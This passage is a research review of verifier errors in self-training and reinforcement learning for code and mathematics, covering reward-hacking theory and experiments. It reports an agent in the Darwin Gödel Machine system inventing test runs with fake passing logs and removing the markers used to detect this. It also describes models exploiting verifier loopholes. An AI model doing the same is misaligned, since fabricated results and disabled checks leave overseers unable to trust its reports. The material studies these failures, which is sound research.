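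Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 30 are correct. The filter accepts 90% of the correct programs (a TPR of 0.9) and 30% of the incorrect ones (an FPR of 0.3), and each new model reproduces the accepted programs exactly. If the filter's errors are random, the odds of correct code triple every round, and the correct share rises from 30% to 56%, then 79%, then 92%.

Now suppose that 10 of the 70 wrong programs are of a kind that the filter always accepts, such as programs that return a default value whenever something goes wrong. The filter accepts 11 of the other 60 (18.3%). It still accepts 21 of the 70 wrong programs in total, so its FPR and J remain 0.3 and 0.6. This time the correct share goes to 56%, 67%, 68% and 66% over the first four rounds, and it falls below half by round 11.

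| Rounds completed | Correct, random errors | Accepted, random errors | Correct, with loophole | Accepted, with loophole | J, with loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 48% | 30% | 48% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 56% | 64% | 56% | 76% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 79% | 78% | 67% | 89% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 92% | 85% | 68% | 92% | −0.07 |
| 4 | 97% | 88% | 66% | 93% | −0.09 |
| 11 | over 99% | 90% | 48% | 95% | −0.10 |

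In the early rounds the filter removes the ordinary wrong programs, and the model improves. Soon the only wrong programs left are those that always pass. Correct programs pass only 90% of the time, so the wrong ones make up a growing share of the training data, and by round 19 the model is worse than when it started. At each moment the model still improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative, and Rad and colleagues allow for rates that drift. But J falls from 0.6 to below zero in three rounds, so measuring it before training doesn't predict the outcome.

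The false negatives determine the result here, although they seem harmless when errors are random. If the filter also accepted all correct programs, the ratio of correct programs to the incorrect ones it always accepts would stay at the original 30 to 10, and the correct share would level off at 75%.

The loophole can also start out very small. If only one program in 1,000 is of the always-accepted kind, and the filter still rejects a tenth of correct code, that kind overtakes correct code after 55 rounds. Its effect on the initial FPR would be too small for most audits to notice. (The calculation assumes unlimited samples, so nothing disappears by chance.)

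Average accuracy at the start is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. A developer also needs to know whether any kind of wrong program passes as often as correct programs do, and whether the model ever writes programs of that kind. Egashira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from controlled training runs, in which neither J nor the initial error rates reliably predicted the result.

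### What the training record leaves out

The acceptance rate in the table gives no warning. It rises in every round, and it rises faster with the loophole than without it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that this is a general problem. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output and also some wrong ones, and they follow the acceptance rate a and the share q of accepted outputs that are wrong. The proportion of all outputs that are correct is a(1 − q). It falls while the acceptance rate rises whenever

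a × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of a).

For example, if the filter's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 49%.

They trace growth in q to two effects. First, the same weights in a neural network produce both correct outputs and wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, so an update that raises the probability of correct outputs relative to rejected ones may raise the probability of accepted wrong ones even more. Second, accepted wrong outputs affect the weights in proportion to their share of all accepted outputs, so their effect grows as they become more common. The calculation above includes neither effect, since it treats each kind of program as growing or shrinking independently of the others. The 75% plateau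 is therefore not a guaranteed minimum for a real model, even if the verifier never rejects correct code.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect these errors from the training record alone. The same verifier could accept only correct outputs in one situation and some wrong ones in another. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so it would produce the same outputs, scores and updates in both, and no monitor that relies on these could tell the two situations apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record, including the penalty for departing from the original model, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct outputs.

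The remedy is to obtain the true verdict on some of the accepted outputs, which the paper calls an audit. The researchers use audits to construct a correction. If it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward, accepted errors become rarer and correct outputs more common. Their impossibility results apply to a monitor that has no other information about what counts as correct. They don't apply to a programmer who reads the accepted programs and recognizes the default-value trick, because that programmer is in effect carrying out an audit.

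### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A verifier with no loopholes would avoid the problem, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. They compare policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are the words or symbols it writes. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, x and y, such that

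proxy(x) > proxy(y) but true(x) < true(y),

where each function is the average reward that the policy earns. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans the same set of rooms. This proxy ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

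This safety disappears when robots can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, averages 0.5 points on both the proxy and the true measure. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true measure, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

The main theorem generalizes this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action, so each reward defines a direction of improvement in the space of policies. If the two directions differ even slightly, some small change in the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum on the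 proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic, still leaves room for such a change.

Skalse and colleagues found a more favorable result for finite sets of policies, for which a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that ranks one above the other must rank them either correctly or backwards. The finite result applies to a developer choosing among a few finished models, but it has little bearing on training, which can adjust a model's probabilities by tiny amounts. It also doesn't show how to find the safe proxy.

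Because a language model's programs vary from one attempt to the next, almost any test suite or quality score is hackable in this sense. One misranked pair of policies is enough to make a score hackable, even if the difference between them is trivial and training would never come near either one. The researchers call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy often does no harm in practice.

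*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, intended to capture realistic cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as requiring a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. Hacking then means that the policy with the best proxy score earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the worked example, the model that scores best under the filter writes only the kind of wrong code that the filter always accepts, so the filter is hackable under both definitions. The loop that levels off at 75% is a milder case. The filter is still hackable in the strict sense, because a model that only exploited the loophole would get a perfect score, but the loop ends far above its starting point of 30%.

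### Which results depend on random errors

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that many apparent contradictions disappear once the type of error is clear. Papers that call an imperfect verifier good enough mostly studied verdicts flipped at random, while those that report severe damage often studied errors that follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

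The prediction that a positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect verifier assumes random errors, enough training, and no penalty for departing from the original model. Formulas that correct for known error rates also assume random errors. One replaces each reward r with (r − FPR)/J, which then averages 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones. With the rates in the worked example, the kind of wrong program that is always accepted would get (1 − 0.3)/0.6, or 1.17, which is still more than the average for correct code. According to the review, a correction of this general type failed on wrong answer keys built from a model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody had tested one against an exploitable false positive.

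Other results hold for any kind of error. A group with equal rewards gives no signal, whether or not the rewards are correct. Group-based training raises the probability of whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also holds regardless of how the errors arise.

J also does not fully predict whether training will improve a model, for reasons unrelated to the verifier. Random rewards have a J of 0 and should produce no improvement, yet they raised the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, and researchers still dispute why. This matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

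The review also reports that some researchers recommend choosing a verifier that avoids false positives above all, while others recommend maximizing J. The better choice depends partly on the method, because a filter's speed depends on TPR/FPR, while the speed of group-based training depends on J/σ. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring any verifier's two error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, which would reveal the fall in J in the worked example.

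They think the largest gap is theoretical. There is an equation for random errors, but none for errors that a model can learn to exploit under group-based training. Moya and colleagues supply part of one, but they analyze the plain average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, and assume that the verifier never rejects correct output.

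## Experiments in which models train on their own output

The theory doesn't establish how large these effects are in working language models. Researchers have tested self-training with no check on the output, with the model evaluating its own output, and with an exact check such as a test suite.

### Training without a check

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest form of self-training on OLMo-2, a family of open models with public training data. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens of text, starting from nothing or from a short fragment of its original training data, and then continued training on that text. Models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) went through three rounds.

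Both models got slowly worse. On six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, none of them about programming, the smaller model's average fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the length of the starting fragment. The larger model's average fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. After three rounds, both models also predicted real text less accurately. The training procedure itself didn't cause the decline, because training on a billion tokens of curated real text instead raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3.

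They also tried a general quality filter. The smaller model generated three times as much text, and the filter kept one third of it, chosen by how predictable each passage was to the model. Training on the middle third left the benchmark average at its starting value of 59.9. The most predictable third gave 59.8, and the least predictable third gave 59.5, the same as no filter. The best filter therefore prevented the benchmark loss but produced no gain, and the model still became worse at predicting real text. The test lasted only one round. The filter's scores came from the model itself, so they added no outside information about which passages were true or useful.

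Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement depends on information that people build into the process. Their experiment shows that a process without such information fails, but they did not test one that has it.

A loop without a check can even make output more correct, for reasons unrelated to truth. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a very small model (10.6 million parameters) on 10,000 logical expressions that all evaluate to true, such as "not (True and False)". In the harshest version of the loop, each new model was trained from scratch only on expressions written by the previous model. A program evaluated every expression to measure the results, but played no part in choosing the training data.

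About 80% of the first model's expressions were true. All of them were true by the sixth generation, but by the 39th the model wrote a single expression over and over.

Correctness rose because true expressions were already in the majority, and each generation made common outputs more common. When the experiment started with only false expressions, the output became entirely false. Of five runs that started with equal numbers of true and false expressions, one moved quickly to true expressions, one moved quickly to false ones, one drifted toward true ones and two stayed balanced.

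Counting distinct expressions detected the collapse late, because the count held steady until about the tenth generation, when the expressions had already become much more alike. Adding new real expressions slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. When the training set grew each generation and 10% of the additions were new real expressions, variety fell by 22% over 50 generations, compared with about 11% when 25% were. Most of these figures come from a single run.

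### Why unchecked code can still help

In experiments at Apple, models got better at writing code after training on their own solutions, which nobody had checked for correctness. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had each of six models write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, then trained each model on the rest of its solutions. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent contest problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The other five models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points.

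Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to how models choose tokens. At some points in a program, which they call locks, only one token is right, such as the value that follows "if n ==". At others, called forks, several choices, such as a loop or a function that calls itself, could lead to a correct program. At a lock, the model gives a little probability to many wrong tokens, and these small risks add up. If a program has 20 locks and the model picks the right token at each with probability 0.9, it gets all of them right only about 12% of the time, compared with about 82% at a probability of 0.99.

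Any single sampling temperature is a compromise between accuracy at locks, where only one token is right, and variety at forks, where several tokens could work. Lowering the temperature reduces errors at locks, but it also makes the model choose the same branch at nearly every fork. Raising it has the opposite effects.

Training can affect locks and forks differently. In the main method, the researchers sampled the training solutions at an adjusted temperature and with truncation, a rule that removes all but the most likely tokens before each choice. At a lock, truncation leaves one token or very few. At a fork it leaves several, and a high temperature makes their probabilities more equal. A model trained on these samples learns to avoid unlikely tokens at locks and to spread probability across several tokens at forks. The developer can then use a higher temperature with fewer errors at locks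 than the original model would make. Changing the temperature of the original model achieved much less, moving its pass@1 only between 41.3% and 43.5%.

If this explanation is right, it shouldn't matter much whether the training solutions are correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling solutions at a very high temperature without truncation, which produced near-gibberish. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. A model trained on them still reached 48.1% at its best setting, provided that the researchers used truncation when sampling from it. The training evidently taught the model little about which programs are correct, but made its existing knowledge easier to use.

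The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because the researchers searched for good temperature settings on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, which may have inflated the result. On an older version of the benchmark, the same model improved from 45.8% to 54.3%.

The experiment also covers only one round. Variety survived that round, since the share of problems that the model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%. But a second round would start from a model that had already lost many of its unlikely tokens, so it would have less to gain from removing more. If truncation had removed a rare but correct token, nothing in the loop would put it back. Results from large models also give some reason for caution. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Llama 3.1 found that their largest model got worse when they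 trained it on its own unfiltered output.

### The model's own verdict

A model can also select its training data by checking its own work. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) had Qwen3 models write several solutions to each problem, judge them in several stages and train on those they accepted. The models improved in mathematics, science and coding, though the method used no tests, known answers or help from another model. The paper acknowledges that a model may accept wrong solutions, and that training on them can reinforce its systematic mistakes or make it more confident in flawed reasoning.

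In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran a loop long enough for this to happen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem. The loop treated the most common answer as correct and used reinforcement learning to reward every attempt that reached it. It never used the true answers.

At first this worked about as well as training with the true answers. On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on separate contest problems roughly matched that of a model trained on true answers, and on all three it was about twice the original model's accuracy. On the third and hardest set, of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving the model beyond that point.

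The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The researchers read the outputs and found strings of nearly random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The reward measured only agreement among the model's answers, so giving one answer to everything earned the maximum. Majority voting had been a useful proxy for correctness only while the model's outputs were still attempts to solve the problems.

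The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early:** They kept back 1% of the problems, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at the same point.
- **Fixing the labels:** They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training stayed stable and reached comparable accuracy.
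- **Using easier problems:** They trained on only the easiest third of the hard set. The model kept improving over three passes through the data, and its accuracy became comparable to that of a model trained on the full set with true answers.

The success of fixed labels helps to identify the cause. When labels changed during training, the model could earn more reward by shifting the majority toward whatever answer was easiest to repeat. Fixing the labels prevented this, although any wrong majority answers stayed wrong. Choosing the easier problems doesn't require the true answers either, because the original model's rate of agreement identified those problems well enough.

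These experiments used mathematics, where two answers can be compared directly. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so majority voting on code would have to compare what the programs do.

### An exact check

In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had models write programming puzzles and solutions. Each puzzle was a short program that tested a proposed answer, so running it showed which solutions were right. Training on puzzles paired with correct solutions more than doubled the models' accuracy on test puzzles.

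Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) repeated a similar cycle in *Beyond Human Data*, using a method called ReST-EM. They had Google's PaLM 2 models write solutions to existing problems, kept the solutions that passed a correctness check and retrained the original model on them. Further rounds kept improving results in mathematics, but in code most of the gain came in the first round and later rounds made results worse.

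Costello and colleagues found the same difference between mathematics and code, but pass@1 did not later decline. They trained Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and kept only solutions that matched known answers or passed tests. Each round replaced the earlier examples with the same number of new ones, so a growing training set can't explain the gains. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), the smaller model's pass@1 rose from 41.9% to 52.5% in the first round and to 57.6% after four. On CodeContests (competitive-programming problems), its pass@1 rose only from 0.90% to 1.14%, while the larger model's rose from 5.1% to 7.3% in the first round and to 7.9% after three.

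The code results come from only 140 test problems. The number that the smaller model solved at least once in 50 attempts rose from 8 to 13 and then fell to 11, so it is unclear whether variety was growing or shrinking. Some of the mathematics gain may be the superficial kind Song and colleagues found, since the test required the known answer in exactly the right format.

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that gains can build up over several rounds. The model, Qwen3-14B, had to turn a short description into a complete video game for Godot, a free game engine. The verifier launched each game in Godot and accepted only those that started without errors.

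The researchers first trained the model on 111 reference games. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of the 111 training descriptions. The researchers added the accepted games to the reference games and retrained from the original Qwen model. Damage from one round could therefore reach the next only through the games. The number of accepted games grew from 67 to 123 and then 186.

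They tested the model on 25 descriptions from four genres kept out of training. A judge model not used in training also counted the games that both launched and followed their description.

| Rounds completed | Attempts that launched | Attempts that launched and followed the description | Share of launched games that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 5.0% | 57% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 7.4% | 54% |
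| 2 | 30.9% | 12.4% | 40% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 14.4% | 34% |

The last column is derived from the two before it, assuming that both describe the same attempts. The launch rate, which the loop used for selection, rose nearly fivefold, while the rate of games that also followed their description rose nearly threefold even though the loop never selected for it. The launch check gives no preference to games that follow their description. Part of the widening gap may also come from harder descriptions, for which the early model could rarely produce a game that launched.

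When the researchers added 67 copies of reference games instead of the model's accepted games, the launch rate fell to 5.6%. A further test showed that the strictness of the check mattered. A looser check, which only opened the project in the engine and ignored many errors, accepted 887 of 888 attempts. Of the 67 games they then used for training, 54 were broken, and the launch rate after one round was 8.6%, no better than before.

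The model probably learned something quite basic. Of the first model's 888 attempts on the training descriptions, 815 failed the strict check, and all 815 contained a syntax error, so the loop had a lot of faulty syntax to correct. The first model could also launch a game for 84% of the test descriptions when given 32 attempts at each, so the loop mainly made occasional successes frequent. Zhou and colleagues cite Strozzi (2026), which found the same limit in another domain with an exact check, where self-training brought out what a model could already do but added no new abilities.

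The researchers repeated the comparison on ordinary programming problems, using a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 20.4% of the test problems. One round of training on programs that passed every test raised this to 25.5%. Training on the same number of programs that passed at least half of their tests, but not all, raised the original score by 2.1 points. Training on programs with valid syntax that failed at least one test did not raise the score, and it reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts by 3.2 points.

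The gain was nearly proportional to the share of correct programs in the training set. In a separate comparison of sets of equal size, training on only correct programs raised pass@1 by 7.4 points, while training on sets in which half the programs were correct raised it by 3.6. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem did not measurably reduce the gain, as long as enough remained to fill the set. This matches the theory for filters, in which false positives do much more harm than false negatives.

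Generating more programs didn't make up for a weak check. With four times as many attempts per problem, the model trained on fully correct programs gained a further 1.6 points, while the one trained on partly correct programs showed no clear gain. A second round with the strict check added 2.6 points, measured on a smaller set of 150 problems. All the experiments tested whether programs work, and none measured whether people could maintain them.

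### When the reward itself falls

An exact check of the code doesn't guarantee stable training. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming problems. A grading program gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the models learned through REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. In a single run of the larger model, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

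The main experiments divided training into ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps each, and the falls in pass rate were smaller. In an average campaign, the larger model's pass rate peaked at 34% and ended at 17%. It was 25% before any training and 11.8% after all ten campaigns. Stopping each campaign soon after its expected peak and continuing from the best saved version raised the final figure to 22.2%, still below the starting point.

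Here the reward fell, which suggests that the fault lay in the optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the model's weights. If the tests had been at fault, the reward should have kept rising while the programs got worse, as happened with majority voting.

Other experiments support this interpretation. Rad and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-3B model against unaltered Python tests, and it improved over a much longer run. Shafayat and colleagues also saw steady improvement when they trained with true answers. Long training can therefore work with an exact reward of 1 or 0.

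The more common fixes did not remove the problem. In a set of longer campaigns, Lin penalized the model for departing from an earlier version of itself, but the pass rate still rose to between 94% and 100% in each campaign and then fell to 10% or less by the end. GRPO raised the larger model's final pass rate to 20.7%. The average drop within a campaign was almost the same, at 16.5 points with GRPO and 17.6 without it, so GRPO mainly helped the model keep more of its progress from one campaign to the next. Lin suggests that continued training narrows the model to a few brittle patterns, but did not measure how varied the model's programs were during these runs.

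The collapse may also have been less sharp than the measurements suggest. A peak is the highest of many noisy readings, so the pass rate would appear to fall afterward even if the model's ability stayed constant. The noise could be large. In one 20-step continuation from a model saved at its peak, the pass rate started at 63%, ended at 81% and averaged 27%. A continuation from a supposedly collapsed model started at 41%, ended at zero and averaged 24%.

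The choice of test problems mattered just as much. After five campaigns, the larger models averaged 12.3% on one set of Python problems and 41.5% on another. An untrained model with 32 billion parameters scored 37.7% and 34.2%, so the trained models were far behind it on the first set and ahead on the second. Lin warns against comparing the two sets directly, but because of this reversal, it is still unclear how extensive the lasting damage was.

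The optimizer also affects how much a verifier's mistakes matter. If the verifier rejects a correct program, a filter only discards it, whereas GRPO trains the model away from it. When Zhou and colleagues rejected a quarter of correct programs during GRPO training, the model's success rate on its training attempts was 60.8%, compared with 69.6% under an accurate verifier. The effect on separate test problems was too uncertain to show whether rejecting correct programs or accepting incorrect ones does more harm under GRPO.

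### Loops that rewrite the agent

Some loops, like those that Iacob and colleagues build on, rewrite only the agent, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions and controls when the model tries again. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a coding agent edits its own source code and then attempts programming tasks. The system archives working versions, and later edits can start from any of them. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. Model collapse can't occur because the underlying model never trains on its own output. The system can also abandon a bad edit by returning to an earlier version.

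The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had never run, and produced false logs in which they passed. The researchers tried to use the loop to correct this by scoring each version on how rarely it invented results, which they detected with special markers in the logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the scoring program could no longer detect invented results even if the agent kept inventing them.

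## Experiments with faulty rewards

Researchers measure how much damage a faulty score like that one can do by optimizing a model against a proxy and checking the result with a measure they trust.

### A small reward model in place of a large one

Human judgments are too expensive to collect in the numbers that such measurements need. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, through either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold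 score rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy score was still rising.

They tracked how far optimization had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is than the old one to write a given output, and averages it over the new model's outputs. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

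best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets the early gain and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. At 60,000 samples the gain is still 1.16, so in this example a developer who only selects among outputs would have to take far more samples than the best number to lose much of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

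Larger proxies had a smaller b and a higher peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. A penalty for departing from the original model worked like stopping early, because it didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

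Random error in the proxy explains only part of the curve. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score 1 point above average, so half of the apparent gain is luck. But the expected true score still rises with the proxy score, so such noise can't produce a decline. The decline requires either a different kind of noise or errors that optimization can exploit. The second is plausible for a learned reward model, since heavy optimization produces answers unlike those the model was trained on, and its errors on them needn't cancel out.

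*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, yet they show the same rise and fall in quality. Correcting for the well-known bias in answer length did not remove the problem.

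Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the attainable gain grows with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The idea is that the best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%, and once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's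 errors.

### Planting the errors

Unlike a learned reward model, a test suite may make only a few, specific mistakes. Egashira and colleagues studied such mistakes by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model being trained attempted 64 new problems four times each. Before training, the models solved about a fifth of the problems.

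The verifier in each run made one kind of error. Some verifiers flipped verdicts at random. Others rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, accepted answers that were close but wrong, or accepted anything containing a chosen word. The table gives pass@1 on 500 new problems.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
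| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues class the random errors and the systematic false negatives as delays, meaning that training is slower but approaches a similar result. Their results mostly support this, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind with a verifier that rejected half of its correct answers. With systematic false negatives, the model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector.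 Both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives were far more harmful, and the two trigger words show why the harm varied so much. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began its answer with the word and then did the sum as before, usually correctly. Once nearly every attempt contained the word, almost all of them earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. Its accuracy levelled off well above where it started, but far short of what training with a sound verifier would have produced.

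The model rewarded for the word "python" began to write Python code for the sum, which it could not run, and then made up the output. For the problem above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The reward had reinforced a whole way of answering, rather than just the use of a word, and this led to poor results on arithmetic.

This verifier never rejected a correct answer. In the earlier filtering calculation, accuracy reached a plateau with such a verifier, but here it fell from about 20% to almost zero. The analysis by Moya and colleagues allows for such a fall.

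To test the explanation more widely, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They first computed each phrase's conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the untrained model's answers were when they contained the phrase. Common phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse. With "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of answers, the model ended up repeating its instructions and its true reward fell to 0.02. Rarer phrases that went with worse answers did little harm. "Let me verify" went with equally bad answers but appeared in only 5.9% of them, and the true reward reached 0.89, about as high as with a sound verifier. Phrases that went with better answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare.

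This is why the initial error rate predicts so little. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer did more damage than accepting them on both sides, even though it initially caused fewer errors. The same trigger can also be harmless to a different model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier had no fault. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it because correct answers earned more reward.

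Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten largely fixed the runs that had leveled off. The trigger stayed in the answers, but the occasional accurate rewards kept the arithmetic improving. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier in every second step. The pattern also held in OLMo3-32B, so it isn't limited to very small models. The study covers only invented errors in arithmetic, and Egashira and colleagues suggest testing it on code next.

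### The errors that a real test suite makes

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran such an experiment on code without planting any faults in the reward. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and MBPP+ later added about 105 for each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems with GRPO, rewarding it in some runs for passing the original tests and in others for passing the added ones, with everything else the same. Each version ran five times for 400 steps, with different random seeds.

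Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question, the analysis and the threshold for a conclusion before collecting the data. This prevents a researcher from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking. The weak tests would count as not materially worse if Zhang could rule out a loss of more than 1.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. On 292 held-out problems, all scored with the added tests, the models trained on strong tests finished 0.20 points ahead. The upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points, so the weak tests met the criterion.

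They passed despite rewarding a good deal of bad code. About 15% of the programs that the weak tests accepted failed the added ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these cases and judged 47.57% to be wrong programs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as mistakes in the added tests. The audit was exploratory, and the figure was nearly 69% before Zhang refined the rules for excluding faulty tests. The false positives also inflated the training score, which was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests. Results on held-out problems did not confirm this gain, so the training score alone would have misled a developer.

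Zhang argues that the wrong programs did so little harm because training selected errors the models already made and did not create new ones. The share of false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, which is evidence that the model had not settled on a trick. A search for signs of deliberate gaming found none. The strongest evidence comes from programs that Zhang sampled from untrained models, keeping those that passed only the weak tests. For 9 of 11 recurring kinds of error, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training.

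The earlier filtering calculation also gives a steady share of false positives when the tests accept every correct program. But training sometimes pushed in the wrong direction. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was wrong, so only bad code was rewarded.

The errors were also predictable before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the original model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. On the 77 problems this check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A developer could run the same check and repair the worst test suites first.

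Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, showed the same concentration of errors and a similarly large share of truly wrong programs. Zhang also doubled the training of both models to 800 steps and found no increase in false positives. The test was sensitive enough to make this result informative for the DeepSeek model, but it would probably have missed a four-point rise in the Meta model.

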